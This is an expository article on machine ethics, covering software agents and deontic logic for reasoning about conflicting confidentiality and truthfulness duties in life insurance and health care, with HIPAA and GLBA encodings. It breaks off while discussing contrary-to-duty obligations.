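# Software agents that reason about conflicting rights and obligations in insurance and health care

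## Why model an institution's moral rules in software agents

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build programs that respect the ethical, legal and social norms of the place they work in. One line of this research models an institution such as an insurer or a hospital. Each program represents a role, has that role's rights and duties, and must choose when the duties conflict. For example, a life insurer wants to know more about one of an applicant's ailments, and the applicant signs a form that lets his own physician answer questions about that ailment only. The physician then sees that the applicant has told the insurer something false on a different point. Speaking up would break his patient's confidence, but keeping quiet would leave the insurer to decide on the policy using false information that he could have corrected. In *SophoLab*, his 2007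 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wiegel lists this among the ways an ordinary application can go wrong.

### Norms, rights and duties that collide

A norm is a rule about what someone in a given role must, may or must not do. A role is a position rather than a person. Whoever treats an insurance applicant has a duty of confidence, while a physician employed by the insurer has different duties towards the same applicant, despite having the same training.

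In *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*, the philosophers van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) take obligation, meaning what a norm requires, as their only basic term. They define a prohibition as an obligation not to do something, and a permission as the absence of a prohibition.

The word "right" is more ambiguous. For van den Hoven and Lokhorst, a right to data protection is a constraint on other people, who may not acquire or pass on information about the applicant without his consent. Wiegel also uses the word for a permission, such as patients' right to tell anyone about their own health. The applicant in the example has both kinds of rights. His signature on the consent form turns a prohibition on the physician into a permission, but only for the ailment named in the form.

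An agent faces a conflict of obligations when it cannot fulfil all the duties that apply to it. Whether the physician faces one depends on the wording of his duty to tell the truth. If it means "say nothing false", he can satisfy both duties by answering the insurer's question and saying nothing more. If it means "do not let a falsehood stand when you know better", he breaks it by staying silent and breaks his duty of confidence by speaking. The stricter reading is plausible, since Van den Hoven and Lokhorst list a duty to prevent people from believing falsehoods among the moral constraints on information. A programmer has to choose one of these readings, though people in an office can leave the point vague for years.

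The British philosopher W. D. Ross supplied the usual way of thinking about such cases. He held that no absolute moral theory is possible and instead proposed a set of prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty in the situation overrides it. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, a 2018 survey of the field by Dennis and Slavkovik, lists these duties as fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-injury, harm-prevention, beneficence, self-improvement and justice. On this view the physician really does have both duties, but the list does not determine which weighs more here. A program that acts on Ross's duties therefore also needs a ranking or some method for arriving at one.

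### From beliefs and goals to a plan

A software agent is a program that acts in some environment, without step-by-step instruction, to meet the objectives its designers gave it. Wiegel takes this definition from the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings and adds three features from another, Michael Wooldridge. An agent reacts to events, takes the initiative when a goal requires it, and interacts with other agents by sending messages. In a model of an insurer, one agent can stand for the applicant's physician, another for the clerk who handles the form, and a third for the employee who assesses the medical risk.

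The Delft researchers used a design called the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. It goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described how people with limited time settle on a plan and stick to it. In software, a belief is an entry in a table of facts. A desire is a goal, which the program treats as an event to handle. An intention is a plan that the program has selected and begun to carry out.

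Suppose the insurer's agent sends the physician's agent a question about the applicant's heart. The message arrives as an event, and the program searches its library of plans, each a list of steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, for those that deal with requests for information. It then checks each plan's conditions against the table of facts, such as whether the person is a patient of this physician and whether the consent form covers the heart. If a plan passes, the program commits to it and runs its steps, which here are to look up the record and send the reply. If none passes, the program doesn't reply.

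A plan to correct a false statement and a plan to protect the patient's privacy may both fit the facts but prescribe opposite actions. The program then needs meta-level reasoning to decide which of the applicable plans or duties should prevail. A BDI agent has a place for such reasoning, but its builder has to supply the content.

Bratman's model also has no separate category for an agent's obligations to others, as it does for goals, so Wiegel and his colleagues had to add one. Wiegel concedes that describing a program in terms of intentions brings in human assumptions that may not suit it, and he leaves open whether a more neutral term such as "goal-directedness" would be better.

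### How much moral reasoning a program needs

The Dartmouth philosopher James Moor, who later sat on Wiegel's thesis committee, sorted machines into four kinds by the part ethics plays in them. The lowest is the ethical impact agent, which affects people for better or worse although nobody designed it with ethics in mind. Wiegel's example is a transmission tower that may harm the health of people living nearby. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers left it no way to do otherwise. An explicit ethical agent represents moral rules, reasons with them, and can give some account of how it reached a judgement. The highest is the full ethical agent, which has consciousness, intentions and free will. Moor did not rule out such a machine, but he and Wiegel were interested in the explicit kind.

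Many office procedures and software systems already have moral rules built in implicitly. Wiegel describes an insurance application in which the medical form is sent in a separate envelope, so the staff who scan the post never see it. A database can likewise show medical fields only to the medical department. Dennis and Slavkovik argue that implicit agents are better wherever they are sufficient, because designers can examine the agents' moral choices while building them and can give assurances about what they will do. They reserve explicit agents for settings that are too unpredictable or complex for implicit ones.

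By this test, many of an insurer's privacy rules need no reasoning agent. The physician's problem is different because both of his duties bear on the same act, and a safeguard such as an envelope cannot satisfy both. The distinction between implicit and explicit agents is less sharp than the names suggest. If the designers decide in advance that confidentiality always outranks correction, the program merely carries out their decision and is still an implicit agent, though a more complicated one. An agent is explicit only to the extent that it weighs something its designers had not already settled. Wiegel wrote in 2007 that a complete explicit ethical agent had yet to be built.

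### The argument from complexity

In 2002, van den Hoven and Lokhorst argued for using machines because reasoning about one person's duties may be trivial, but reasoning about everyone's duties together may be of "mind-boggling complexity". They had in mind organisations with hundreds of employees and thousands of clients, all with their own permissions, responsibilities and sources of information and misinformation.

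Wiegel illustrates this with a house purchase in which the buyer takes out a mortgage with a life insurance policy attached. Twenty people or offices handle some part of the transaction, among them the buyer's employer, a laboratory, the insurer's physician, two help desks and a notary's assistant. They deal with at least four kinds of information: personal, financial, medical, and the terms of the policy. Twenty parties and four kinds of information allow 1,520 one-step transfers (20 × 19 × 4), and somebody should be able to say whether the rules require, permit or forbid each one. The number of one-step transfers grows roughly with the square of the number of parties, which is slower than the exponential growth in complexity that Wiegel describes. But the number of routes a fact can take through several parties does grow at least that fast.

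Information can leak along those routes even when every employee follows instructions. Suppose the insurer's help desk may tell the bank how far an application has got, and "waiting for blood tests" counts as a stage. The bank then learns something about the buyer's health. Wiegel also gives a cause of such leaks. The client hands over information as a whole and on certain conditions, but the organisation then divides it among departments, and nobody wrote the conditions with that division in mind.

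This is a persuasive argument for using a computer, though van den Hoven and Lokhorst don't measure how often people in a real organisation lose track. It is a weaker argument for using agents. In the 2002 paper they looked mainly to theorem provers, programs that derive what follows from a set of formulas, and admitted that the existing ones were extremely user-unfriendly. A theorem prover can show that a set of rules permits a leak without simulating any employees. Agents are more useful when the order of events matters, because someone changes a record or withdraws consent halfway through, or when the program itself will handle the information.

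### Three aims and the Delft project

People build these models for different purposes, and evidence that is enough for one purpose can be nearly worthless for another.

One aim is to understand a moral theory better by implementing it in software. The evidence for success is a faithful translation into code that reveals something readers of the theory had missed. Wiegel tried to program agents to obey commands of the form "thou shalt not" and concluded that such commands identify acts by their effects, although they seem to name the acts themselves. This may be worth knowing even if the program is never used in patient care. He adds that such experiments must be open to checking and repetition, and that most research in the field, including his own, falls short of this.

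A program meant to advise staff must also give advice that people competent to judge consider sound in the cases staff actually face, and staff must decide better with it than without it. Running without errors is not evidence that a program meets either requirement. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst mention decision-support systems and computer checklists of this kind, but as a separate line of research.

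The most demanding aim is to constrain a program that acts. When a program releases a patient's file itself instead of advising a person who decides, a single wrong release is a breach, however good the program's average record. Evidence that the program will act correctly therefore has to cover untested situations, and the facts the program relies on as well as its reasoning. Dennis and Slavkovik want such a machine to identify the right action and be unable to take any other, in a way that a regulator could check.

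The work at Delft moved between the first of these aims and the last. It began with a computer model of utilitarian voters, which Wiegel wrote to test claims in a philosophical dispute about whether to follow rules or judge each act by itself. He then looked for a more general way to model moral ideas and took up deontic epistemic action logic (DEAL), which van den Hoven and Lokhorst had proposed in 2002. DEAL combines operators for obligation, knowledge and action. Wiegel joined it to the BDI design and to JACK, a commercial package for building agents. A director at the financial group ING paid for the software, which Wiegel considered brave because no one knew what would come of it.

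In 2005 the three men published the paper on the life-insurance application, which Wiegel reprinted with slight changes in his thesis. Its two declared purposes are to do research on a scale that armchair philosophy cannot reach and to create an environment in which information is safer than under rules on paper. The paper's main novelty, an agent that guards a piece of information and controls who receives it, serves the second, practical purpose, and so the aim of constraining a program that acts. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst had already said they shared the vision of the cypherpunks, activists who wanted to protect privacy through technology instead of legislation. One experiment had to serve both purposes, although a data-protection officer would need much more than a demonstration that may satisfy a philosopher.

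Wiegel's 2007 thesis is more restrained. He writes that he builds agents primarily to experiment and to help theorising, not for people to rely on. He treats the insurance chapter as an exception because it applies a theory, while the other chapters examine one. In 2009 he returned to the practical side in a paper on creating well-behaving artificial agents, written with Jan van den Berg, who had been his second supervisor.

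## Recording who has which rights and duties

An agent can weigh only the duties that someone has recorded for it. For the life-insurance application, the Delft researchers recorded them in two ways. The first is a role-rights matrix, a table listing each role's rights and duties regarding a kind of data. The second is a sphere, the setting in which someone gave information and within which others may use it. Anyone who knows the business can check both without reading code, and doing so reveals several gaps.

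### The application and what can go wrong

Wiegel gives the case five roles, six pieces of data and three spheres. A client fills in a form with three parts: general details such as his address and marital status, the policy he wants, and his medical history. An administrative employee in the new-business department processes the general details and the policy request. The medical history goes separately to the medical department, where a medical underwriter, who assesses the health risk, compares it with the insurer's acceptance policy. If necessary, the underwriter consults a physician employed by the insurer.

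If the form doesn't contain enough information to reach a conclusion, the underwriter tells the client that the insurer needs more from his attending physician, the doctor who treats him. If the client wants to continue, he signs a consent form that lets the attending physician discuss his medical data only as far as the application requires, and only in reply to a concrete question about a specific section of the medical form. The insurer's physician then writes to the attending physician about a particular ailment or treatment. There are then six pieces of data: the three parts of the form, the acceptance policy, the consent and this letter.

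Wiegel lists five ways in which interests can conflict or somebody can make a mistake:

- The insurer asks the attending physician about something the consent does not cover.
- The attending physician sees that the client gave false information on a point outside the consent.
- The insurer, or one of its employees, sells data to a pharmaceutical firm for marketing.
- The client puts medical information in the wrong envelope, and it reaches the administrative employee instead of the underwriter.
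- Marketers ask for information about policyholders to use in the company's policy-making.

Of the five cases, only the one involving false information is strictly a conflict of obligations. The others are requests that someone should refuse or limit, a clear abuse, and a mistake with an envelope. A good record of rights and duties should still provide an answer in all five.

### How a sphere limits the use of data

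The idea of a sphere comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Walzer divides society into spheres, each with its own kind of good. People may distribute that good as they like, provided that nobody uses success in one sphere to dominate another. A politician, for example, may not use political power to gain an advantage in trade. Wiegel applies the same restriction to information. What a patient tells his physician may not count in an insurance assessment unless the patient explicitly agrees.

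In the model, every piece of data gets a label for its sphere when someone first records it. Anyone who requests the data must state the intended use, which the program compares with the label. The first sphere is the decision on a client's application. The client supplies his form for this purpose, on the understanding that the information stays inside the company and only some people there may use it. The second is policy-making, such as finding out which body-mass index goes with a higher risk, for which the company may use client data only in anonymised form. The third is the exchange with the attending physician, within the limits of the consent.

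These labels are enough to settle three of the five cases. The attending physician may decline a question that the consent does not cover. The client never allowed data to leave the company, so it may not be sold to a pharmaceutical firm. Marketers may have anonymised figures for policy-making, but no names. However, the check depends on an honest statement of purpose. Each role also has its own sphere, so a marketer could not claim to be deciding on an application. An underwriter with a private reason for looking at the data could still make that claim.

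### Testing the matrix

Wiegel prints one matrix, for medical data:

| Role | Right to provide data | Right to consent or delegate a right | Right to use data | Duty to tell the truth | Duty to protect patient's privacy | Right to decide on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Administrative employee | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Medical underwriter | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
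| Insurer's physician | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attending physician | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

When the client puts the medical form in the wrong envelope, the administrative employee who opens it has no right to use the form, so she may not let it influence her work on the application. But she also has no duty to protect the client's privacy, probably because the separate envelope normally keeps medical data away from her. If so, giving her no such duty is harmless only as long as everyone uses the right envelope.

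Whether she may gossip about the form depends on what "no" means in the column on providing data. On van den Hoven and Lokhorst's definition of permission, a person without permission to provide data must not provide it. She then may not gossip about the form, but she also may not forward it to the medical underwriter, which she ought to do. If "no" means only that the matrix gives her no permission, without forbidding anything, she may forward the form, but nothing in her row forbids telling a colleague about it. The column doesn't specify the recipient, so neither reading permits forwarding the form while forbidding gossip about it.

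The spheres don't clearly help. Wiegel defines them by purpose, and the employee is working on the application for which the client supplied the form, so the form would still be within its sphere. A diagram later in the chapter instead shows spheres as groups of staff, with medical and application staff in separate groups. In that diagram the form has crossed a boundary, but according to the accompanying text, personal data may pass between those two departments. The simplest fix is to give everyone who ends up with medical data a duty to keep it confidential and to send misdirected data to the right place.

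The column on consent and delegation contradicts the text beside the matrix. The text states that only the client can grant certain permissions to other roles, but the column also has a "yes" for both physicians. The heading probably combines a client's power to consent to the disclosure of facts about himself with a physician's power to delegate work to an assistant, who then holds some of the physician's rights and duties by proxy. Splitting the column in two would remove the contradiction.

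Wiegel's examples in logic also conflict with the matrix over delegation. One example is a general rule that anyone with a right to do something may grant that right to somebody else. Under this rule, the underwriter, who may use medical data, could authorise the administrative employee to use it without asking the client. The matrix gives the underwriter no power to delegate, so an agent programmed with both would reach contradictory conclusions about whether the underwriter may do this.

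The matrix also has no column for changing data, although according to the text the attending physician may amend the medical record and the client may not. The attending physician's "yes" under providing data is unconditional, so the requirement of consent has to come from elsewhere. More oddly, only the administrative employee has a right to decide on acceptance, yet she is the one person who may not use the medical data. This makes sense if the medical department sends her only a verdict, but the six pieces of data don't include one.

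Wiegel offers the matrix as a limited example, and an insurer's staff could find and correct these faults in a meeting. They matter more in software, because a program would follow the faulty entry, while an experienced clerk would probably take the form to the medical department.

### How fast the record grows

The printed matrix has 30 entries, one for each combination of five roles with six rights and duties. A separate matrix for each of the six pieces of data in each of the three spheres would bring the total to 540 entries (5 × 6 × 6 × 3). Some of these would be meaningless, such as a right to decide on acceptance for the consent form.

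Wiegel's claim of exponential growth is too strong for the size of the record, as it was for one-step transfers. Each new role adds 108 entries, whereas under exponential growth it would multiply the total by a fixed factor. Doubling all four numbers multiplies the total by 16, to 8,640, which is steep but polynomial growth.

If every cell holds a yes or a no, the number of ways to fill in the table grows exponentially, doubling with each added cell. A table of 540 cells can be filled in 2<sup>540</sup> ways, a number with 163 digits, but nobody has to inspect them all to write one sensible version. An insurer could keep 540 entries in a spreadsheet, so the length of the table is a weaker reason for automation than the many routes that data can take between roles.

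### From social norms to clauses of law

Wiegel assumes the entries "according to need and custom" and does not discuss where they come from. Another group of researchers, most of them computer scientists at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon, took their norms from legislation, so anyone could check the result against the text.

They began with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum developed at New York University. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its context. *Economist on Contextual Integrity* (Zimmer, 2007) reproduces a passage from The Economist that names four things such a norm depends on: the context, the capacities in which sender and recipient act, the type of information, and the principle on which it passes between them. This resembles a sphere with the recipient added, which the insurance matrix lacks.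 A norm of this form can let an administrative employee send a medical form in confidence to the medical underwriter and nobody else.

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, put some aspects of the theory of contextual integrity into logic. Their norms either allow a transmission of information (positive norms) or disallow it (negative norms), and can depend on what the people concerned did earlier or must do later. They claim that this captures many notions of privacy in American legislation, including HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, and GLBA, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on customer data at financial institutions. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, count only five clauses of HIPAA and four of GLBA in that encoding, and describe it as a proof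 of concept. They had to add three things that the earlier logic could not express: deadlines in real time, the purpose of a disclosure, and clauses that refer back to the law's own definition of a lawful disclosure.

In 2007 Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Sundaram turned from statutes to a working organisation in *Privacy and Utility in Business Processes*. They modelled MyHealth@Vanderbilt, a web portal through which patients of Vanderbilt's medical centre exchange messages with its staff. The model gives people roles and responsibilities and tags messages by the kind of personal information they contain. The researchers could then ask whether a way of routing messages protects privacy and still gets the hospital's work done. The insurance matrix doesn't cover whether the work gets done, so an agent that never answered anyone would breach hardly any entry. But the model covered only one messaging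 process, not all the hospital's rules, and it relied on people to tag messages correctly. A program that checks tags cannot detect that a message tagged as being about an appointment also describes a symptom.

### Encoding HIPAA and GLBA

DeYoung and colleagues wanted to learn whether such methods work on whole laws instead of selected clauses. They encoded the 84 clauses of HIPAA and 15 clauses of GLBA that govern the transmission of information. They published the encoding, with the legal text and explanations, as a separate report of about 120 pages, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*. They used the HIPAA privacy rule as it stood in August 2002, so anyone applying the encoding today must first compare it with later amendments.

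Under their rule for combining clauses, a disclosure is lawful if at least one positive norm permits it and it satisfies every negative norm. For example, HIPAA permits a hospital to disclose health information for treatment, but requires the patient's authorisation before anyone discloses a psychotherapist's notes. So although the first norm permits a hospital to send such notes to another clinic for treatment, the hospital still needs the patient's authorisation, unless an exception applies.

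The two laws also have opposite defaults. HIPAA forbids any disclosure that no clause permits, and it consists mostly of permissions (58, with seven negative norms and 19 exceptions). GLBA has five negative norms and ten exceptions, and it allows any disclosure they do not rule out. An insurer that leaves a cell of its matrix empty must choose one of these defaults. Under HIPAA's, the administrative employee may tell nobody about the stray medical form unless an entry permits it, while under GLBA's she may tell anyone unless an entry forbids it.

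Encoding the text of GLBA exposed a loophole. If a bank gives a customer's details to an outside firm, that firm may pass them to a second outsider only if the bank could lawfully have done so directly. But the clause binds only firms that received the details from a financial institution, so it does not restrict what the second outsider does with them. DeYoung and colleagues propose extending the clause to all information that originated at a financial institution, however many times it has been passed on. Lawyers would have to judge whether Congress intended the gap, which a reader of the clause could easily miss.

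They found HIPAA unclear on how far the stated purpose of a disclosure limits later use of the information. For example, a doctor might send a patient's blood to a laboratory for analysis and forget to mention billing. If the purpose limits every later use, the laboratory can't use the information to send a bill, and the analysis may never get done. If the purpose covers only the transmission, the laboratory may use the information in any other lawful way. HIPAA doesn't settle this, so a programmer has to choose an interpretation.

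DeYoung and colleagues did not encode sections with abstract requirements, such as GLBA's instruction to develop standards for the security of customer records. The clauses they did encode contain conditions that a program cannot check by itself. For example, a hospital may give the police information about a dead patient if it suspects that a crime caused the death. The formula for this clause includes that suspicion as a condition, and a person has to enter whether the hospital has it. All but one of the 99 clauses depend on classifying what a message contains. Nearly all the HIPAA clauses, and half of those in GLBA, depend on someone's purpose or belief.

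The researchers estimated how much checking by people would remain if an organisation standardised its messages and designed its procedures with the law in mind:

| Human checking for each disclosure | HIPAA (84 clauses) | GLBA (15 clauses) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| A little, by trained non-experts | 30 | 4 |
| Substantial, by medical or legal experts | 37 | 3 |

These estimates come from reading the clauses, not from measurements in a hospital, and they count clauses rather than disclosures. A hospital might rely on a few easy clauses for most disclosures. Still, 37 of the 84 HIPAA clauses would need expert judgement even after a complete formalisation, and a software physician would have to replace that judgement.

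Later work made encodings of this kind easier to query. *Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies* (2022) describes a system that lets users simulate what people in given roles might do under HIPAA and see which clauses a sequence of events violates. An insurer could use something similar to find out where a misdirected form might end up.

### When law, professional codes and custom differ

A faithful encoding of a law may still be a poor record of what people owe each other. DeYoung and colleagues use "norm" to mean a clause in logical form, and caution that they are not implying the clause captures an appropriate social norm. HIPAA departs from one popular idea of privacy, that individuals should control what others learn about them, by letting a hospital disclose records for treatment or disease control without the patient's consent. In Wiegel's insurance case, the attending physician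 must not tell the insurer anything until the client has signed. Both rules can be right, since treatment serves the patient and underwriting serves the insurer, but copying the treatment rule into the insurance model would be a serious mistake.

Physicians also have professional codes, which can be stricter than the law. The method for combining clauses of one law can include these codes by treating each prohibition as another negative norm that every disclosure must satisfy. If the law permits a disclosure but the code forbids it, the physician can comply with both by keeping silent. But some laws require disclosure. HIPAA, for instance, obliges a hospital to respond to a patient's request for his own records, typically within 30 days. If the code forbids a disclosure that the law requires, recording both duties carefully doesn't resolve the conflict, and someone has to rank them.

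Custom is harder to record because nobody has enacted it. One option is to survey people, as Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) did in *Crowdsourcing Verifiable Contextual Integrity Norms*, which collected norms from ordinary users and turned them into logic. The results show what respondents find acceptable, which can help an insurer avoid surprising its clients, but not whether respondents are right or have considered underwriting. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, find the same limitation across research on human-computer interaction, where mostly quantitative studies identify which information flows count as appropriate but rarely use the full theory of contextual integrity to evaluate them.

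Leaving out the evaluation matters because the parties who shape a custom often profit from it. Nissenbaum (2007) observes that practices which threaten privacy usually bring some benefit too, and that where philosophical theories give no guidance, stakeholders fight for the policies that suit them. She proposed contextual integrity as a remedy. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that, as a legal standard, it would systematically favour data-hungry corporations over individuals. The worry applies with some force to an insurer that fills in its own matrix. If its staff have shared medical details with the sales department for years, a survey of office practice would record the sharing as normal.

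Law is therefore the safest starting point, since it is public and binds the insurer whatever its habits are. Professional codes can add restrictions for the people they bind. Custom should enter the record only when a named person has approved it and can explain it to a client. In the case of the stray medical form, a physician's code does not bind the administrative employee, a statute like HIPAA places its duties on organisations rather than on her, and office habit may be to read the page before passing it on. A named person at the insurer has to decide that she owes the client confidentiality and change the "no" in her row to a "yes".

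## Stating obligations in logic and finding the conflicts

A "yes" in the role-rights matrix gives a role a duty, but a program also needs a statement of who must act, on what condition and with what result. A logical formula has to include all of this. Writing the formulas reveals conflicts that are not visible in the matrix and removes some that came only from loose wording.

### The operators of DEAL

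DEAL takes its operators from three older logics. The operator O, "it is obligatory that", comes from deontic logic. If A stands for "the physician answers the insurer's letter", then OA means that the physician must answer it. Permission and prohibition are defined using O and ¬, which means "not". PA, "A is permitted", is short for ¬O¬A, and FA, "A is forbidden", is short for O¬A.

Epistemic logic adds the formulas K<sub>a</sub>A ("agent a knows that A") and B<sub>a</sub>A ("agent a believes that A"). An agent can know only what is true but can believe something false. The insurance case depends on this difference, because the insurer may believe that the applicant never had a certain illness while the attending physician knows otherwise.

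The logic of action adds [a stit: A], which means "agent a sees to it that A". Without it, the formula OK<sub>z</sub>A means only that the insurer z ought to know A and doesn't specify who should tell the insurer. O[y stit: K<sub>z</sub>A] means that the physician y ought to see to it that the insurer knows A. Wiegel abbreviates "sees to it that someone knows" as *Inform*.

Modeling delegation with this operator can produce bans that have no effect. In one extension of the logic to several agents, which van den Hoven and Lokhorst single out, an agent cannot see to it that a different agent sees to something. A rule forbidding a physician to see to it that his assistant informs the insurer would therefore forbid something already impossible, and the physician could tell the assistant to inform the insurer without breaking it. To prevent this, the programmer has to forbid the physician to give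 that instruction.

Van den Hoven and Lokhorst also conceded that hardly anyone had studied formulas mixing the three kinds of operator. Their source for the action operator, a 2001 book by Nuel Belnap and two colleagues, did not cover all three together. This gap has practical effects. For example, Wiegel sensibly assumes that anyone with a duty to inform knows the fact in question, but this does not follow from the axioms of the three separate logics, so a theorem prover would need it as an extra rule.

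### Three rules of the insurance case

Wiegel gives several rules in this notation. In the three below, x is a patient, y a physician, z any person and A(x) a fact about x. The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and each formula holds for every x, y and z.

- Everyone may tell anyone facts about himself: P[x stit: K<sub>z</sub>A(x)].
- A physician must inform his patient of any fact about the patient: Physician(y, x) → O[y stit: K<sub>x</sub>A(x)].
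- A physician must not give anyone health information about a patient without the patient's consent: (Physician(y, x) ∧ ¬Consent(x)) → F[y stit: K<sub>z</sub>A(x)].

The ban on disclosure is stricter than Wiegel could have intended, because "anyone" includes the patient. If a patient has signed nothing, the ban forbids his physician from telling him his own diagnosis, but the duty to inform patients requires it. Adding the condition that z is not x removes the conflict.

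The ban is also too weak. Consent(x) records only that the patient has consented, so consent to disclose information about his heart would also lift the ban on disclosing his psychiatric history, and would do so for every recipient. The consent form in the insurance case is much narrower, so a formula that matches it needs Consent(x, z, A), where x is the patient, z is the recipient and A is the fact.

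Neither slip affected Wiegel's program, because he used the formulas as an informal specification and translated them into code by hand. No compiler for modal logic existed. He also cites Joseph Halpern's result that deciding whether a formula in such logics can be true is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows faster than any polynomial. In one of the propositions he defended along with his thesis, he rates combined modal logics highly for describing how an agent ought to behave but sees little use for them in building an agent that behaves that way. Using the formulas informally has a drawback, though, since a theorem prover would have found the contradiction over the patient's own diagnosis at once.

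### Why standard deontic logic cannot represent a real conflict

These repairs do not remove the physician's conflict between confidentiality and correction. Let h stand for "the applicant has had the illness", and let d stand for [y stit: K<sub>z</sub>h], meaning that the physician informs the insurer of it. The applicant has not consented, so the ban gives O¬d. On the strict reading of the duty of truth, the physician must correct a falsehood he knows about, which gives Od.

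Van den Hoven and Lokhorst built DEAL on standard deontic logic. It adds three things to ordinary propositional logic:

- the distribution axiom, O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- axiom D, ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)
- the rule of necessitation, by which Op is a theorem whenever p is

With these, the physician's two duties lead to disaster in a few steps:

1. Od, from the duty to correct.
2. O¬d, from the ban on disclosure.
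3. Od ∧ O¬d, by joining them.
4. ¬(Od ∧ O¬d), by axiom D.
5. Any formula q at all. From line 3, "(Od ∧ O¬d) or q" follows, and line 4 rules out the part in brackets.

The usual semantics divides possible worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, and Op is true when p holds in every ideal world. Axiom D requires that at least one ideal world exists. The physician cannot both inform and not inform the insurer in the same world, so no ideal world can satisfy both duties.

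Dropping axiom D would block this proof, but the two duties would still imply that everything is obligatory. The formula d → (¬d → q) is true in ordinary logic for any q. Necessitation puts an O in front of it, and two uses of the distribution axiom turn it into Od → (O¬d → Oq). Given both duties, Oq follows for every q, so the physician must also publish every patient's file. A conflict over one applicant would therefore make the program's conclusions about all the others worthless. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, call this deontic explosion.

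A programmer could easily miss such a conflict, because the rules are conditional and contradict each other only when the facts trigger both. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, compare several definitions of a coherent set of norms. One tests the norms against each of their conditions separately. The physician's rules pass this test because neither a missing consent nor a known falsehood causes a conflict by itself. Another definition, which the paper credits to an anonymous reviewer, tests every consistent combination of the conditions and finds the conflict. The number of combinations grows quickly, up to 1,023 for ten conditions, which is a reason to leave the search to a machine.

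### A conflict that exact wording removes

The conflict came from the strict reading of the duty of truth. A duty not to lie only forbids the physician to make the insurer believe something he knows to be false:

K<sub>y</sub>h → F[y stit: B<sub>z</sub>¬h]

The ban on disclosure forbids him to make the insurer know h. Both are prohibitions, so he breaks neither by keeping silent about the illness. A duty not to cause a false belief does not entail a duty to cause a true one. To get the conflict back, someone has to add the stricter rule explicitly:

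(K<sub>y</sub>h ∧ B<sub>z</sub>¬h) → O[y stit: K<sub>z</sub>h]

Whether silence can count as deception depends on the action operator. Roughly, an agent sees to a result when its choice guarantees the result and another choice would not have done so. If the physician were the only person who could ever correct the insurer, his silence would guarantee that the false belief continued, and he would count as seeing to it. In the insurance case, the applicant could still admit the truth or the insurer could order an examination, so the physician's silence does not guarantee that the belief continues. If a programmer leaves these possibilities out to keep the model small, the physician's silence may count as deception in the model.

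The insurer could also ask whether the rest of the form is correct. The physician can't say yes without lying, so he has to decline to answer. Declining follows the wording of both rules, but an experienced underwriter may guess the reason.

### Two readings of a conditional duty

The correction rule has the form "if the agent believes something, it must inform". There are two ways to write this:

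- O(B<sub>y</sub>h → d): it is obligatory that, if the agent believes h, it informs.
- B<sub>y</sub>h → Od: if the agent believes h, it is obligatory that it informs.

In their 2009 paper, Wiegel and van den Berg put O in front of the whole conditional, as in O(B<sub>y</sub>h → d). An agent can satisfy this obligation either by informing the insurer or by not believing h, so a physician's agent that never opens the patient's record complies. The form also gives little guidance to an agent that does believe h, because standard deontic logic does not derive Od from O(B<sub>y</sub>h → d) and B<sub>y</sub>h. The distribution axiom yields Od only if the agent is also obliged to believe h.

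With O inside the conditional, Od follows as soon as the agent has the belief, which is what a designer normally wants. But Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) point out a different problem in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*. The ordinary "if" of logic makes a conditional true whenever its condition is false. The formula "if he believes it, he must burn the record" is therefore true on any day when the physician does not believe that the applicant was ill. This does no harm that day, but nobody inspecting the true formulas could tell which express real norms and which are true only because their conditions are false.

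Engesser and Ciabattoni solve this by having the designer list conditional norms explicitly. In their notation, **O**(d | B<sub>y</sub>h) is a separate item whose truth does not depend on whether the condition is false. The logic lets the agent infer **O**d when the condition holds.

None of this requires the agent to look at the record. An agent that avoids forming the belief satisfies the 2009 formulation and never triggers the other. Engesser and Ciabattoni's language cannot express a duty to hold a belief, so the designer would have to require an act instead, such as reading the whole medical form.

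Mistaken beliefs also cause problems. If the agent wrongly believes that the applicant was ill, the rule obliges it to make the insurer *know* this, which is impossible because no one can know something false. An agent may do everything it believes it must and still break a norm. Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish the best decision given the agent's beliefs from the best decision given the facts.

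### Duties that arise from a breach

A program also needs rules for the time after something has gone wrong. Suppose the physician has already told the insurer about the illness without consent. Let n mean "the physician notifies the patient of a breach". Four statements describe the situation:

1. He must not disclose: O¬d.
2. It ought to be that, if he does not disclose, he sends no notice of a breach: O(¬d → ¬n).
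3. If he discloses, he must notify the patient: d → On.
4. He has disclosed: d.

A person reading these statements finds nothing wrong with them. But in standard deontic logic, the ban and the rule against false alarms imply O¬n by the distribution axiom. The disclosure and the duty to notify imply On. These two obligations contradict each other under axiom D, so any statement can again be derived.

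Logicians use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty, like the one to notify, that applies only when someone has broken another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published this puzzle about such duties in 1963, using the example of a man who ought to help his neighbours and tell them he is coming.

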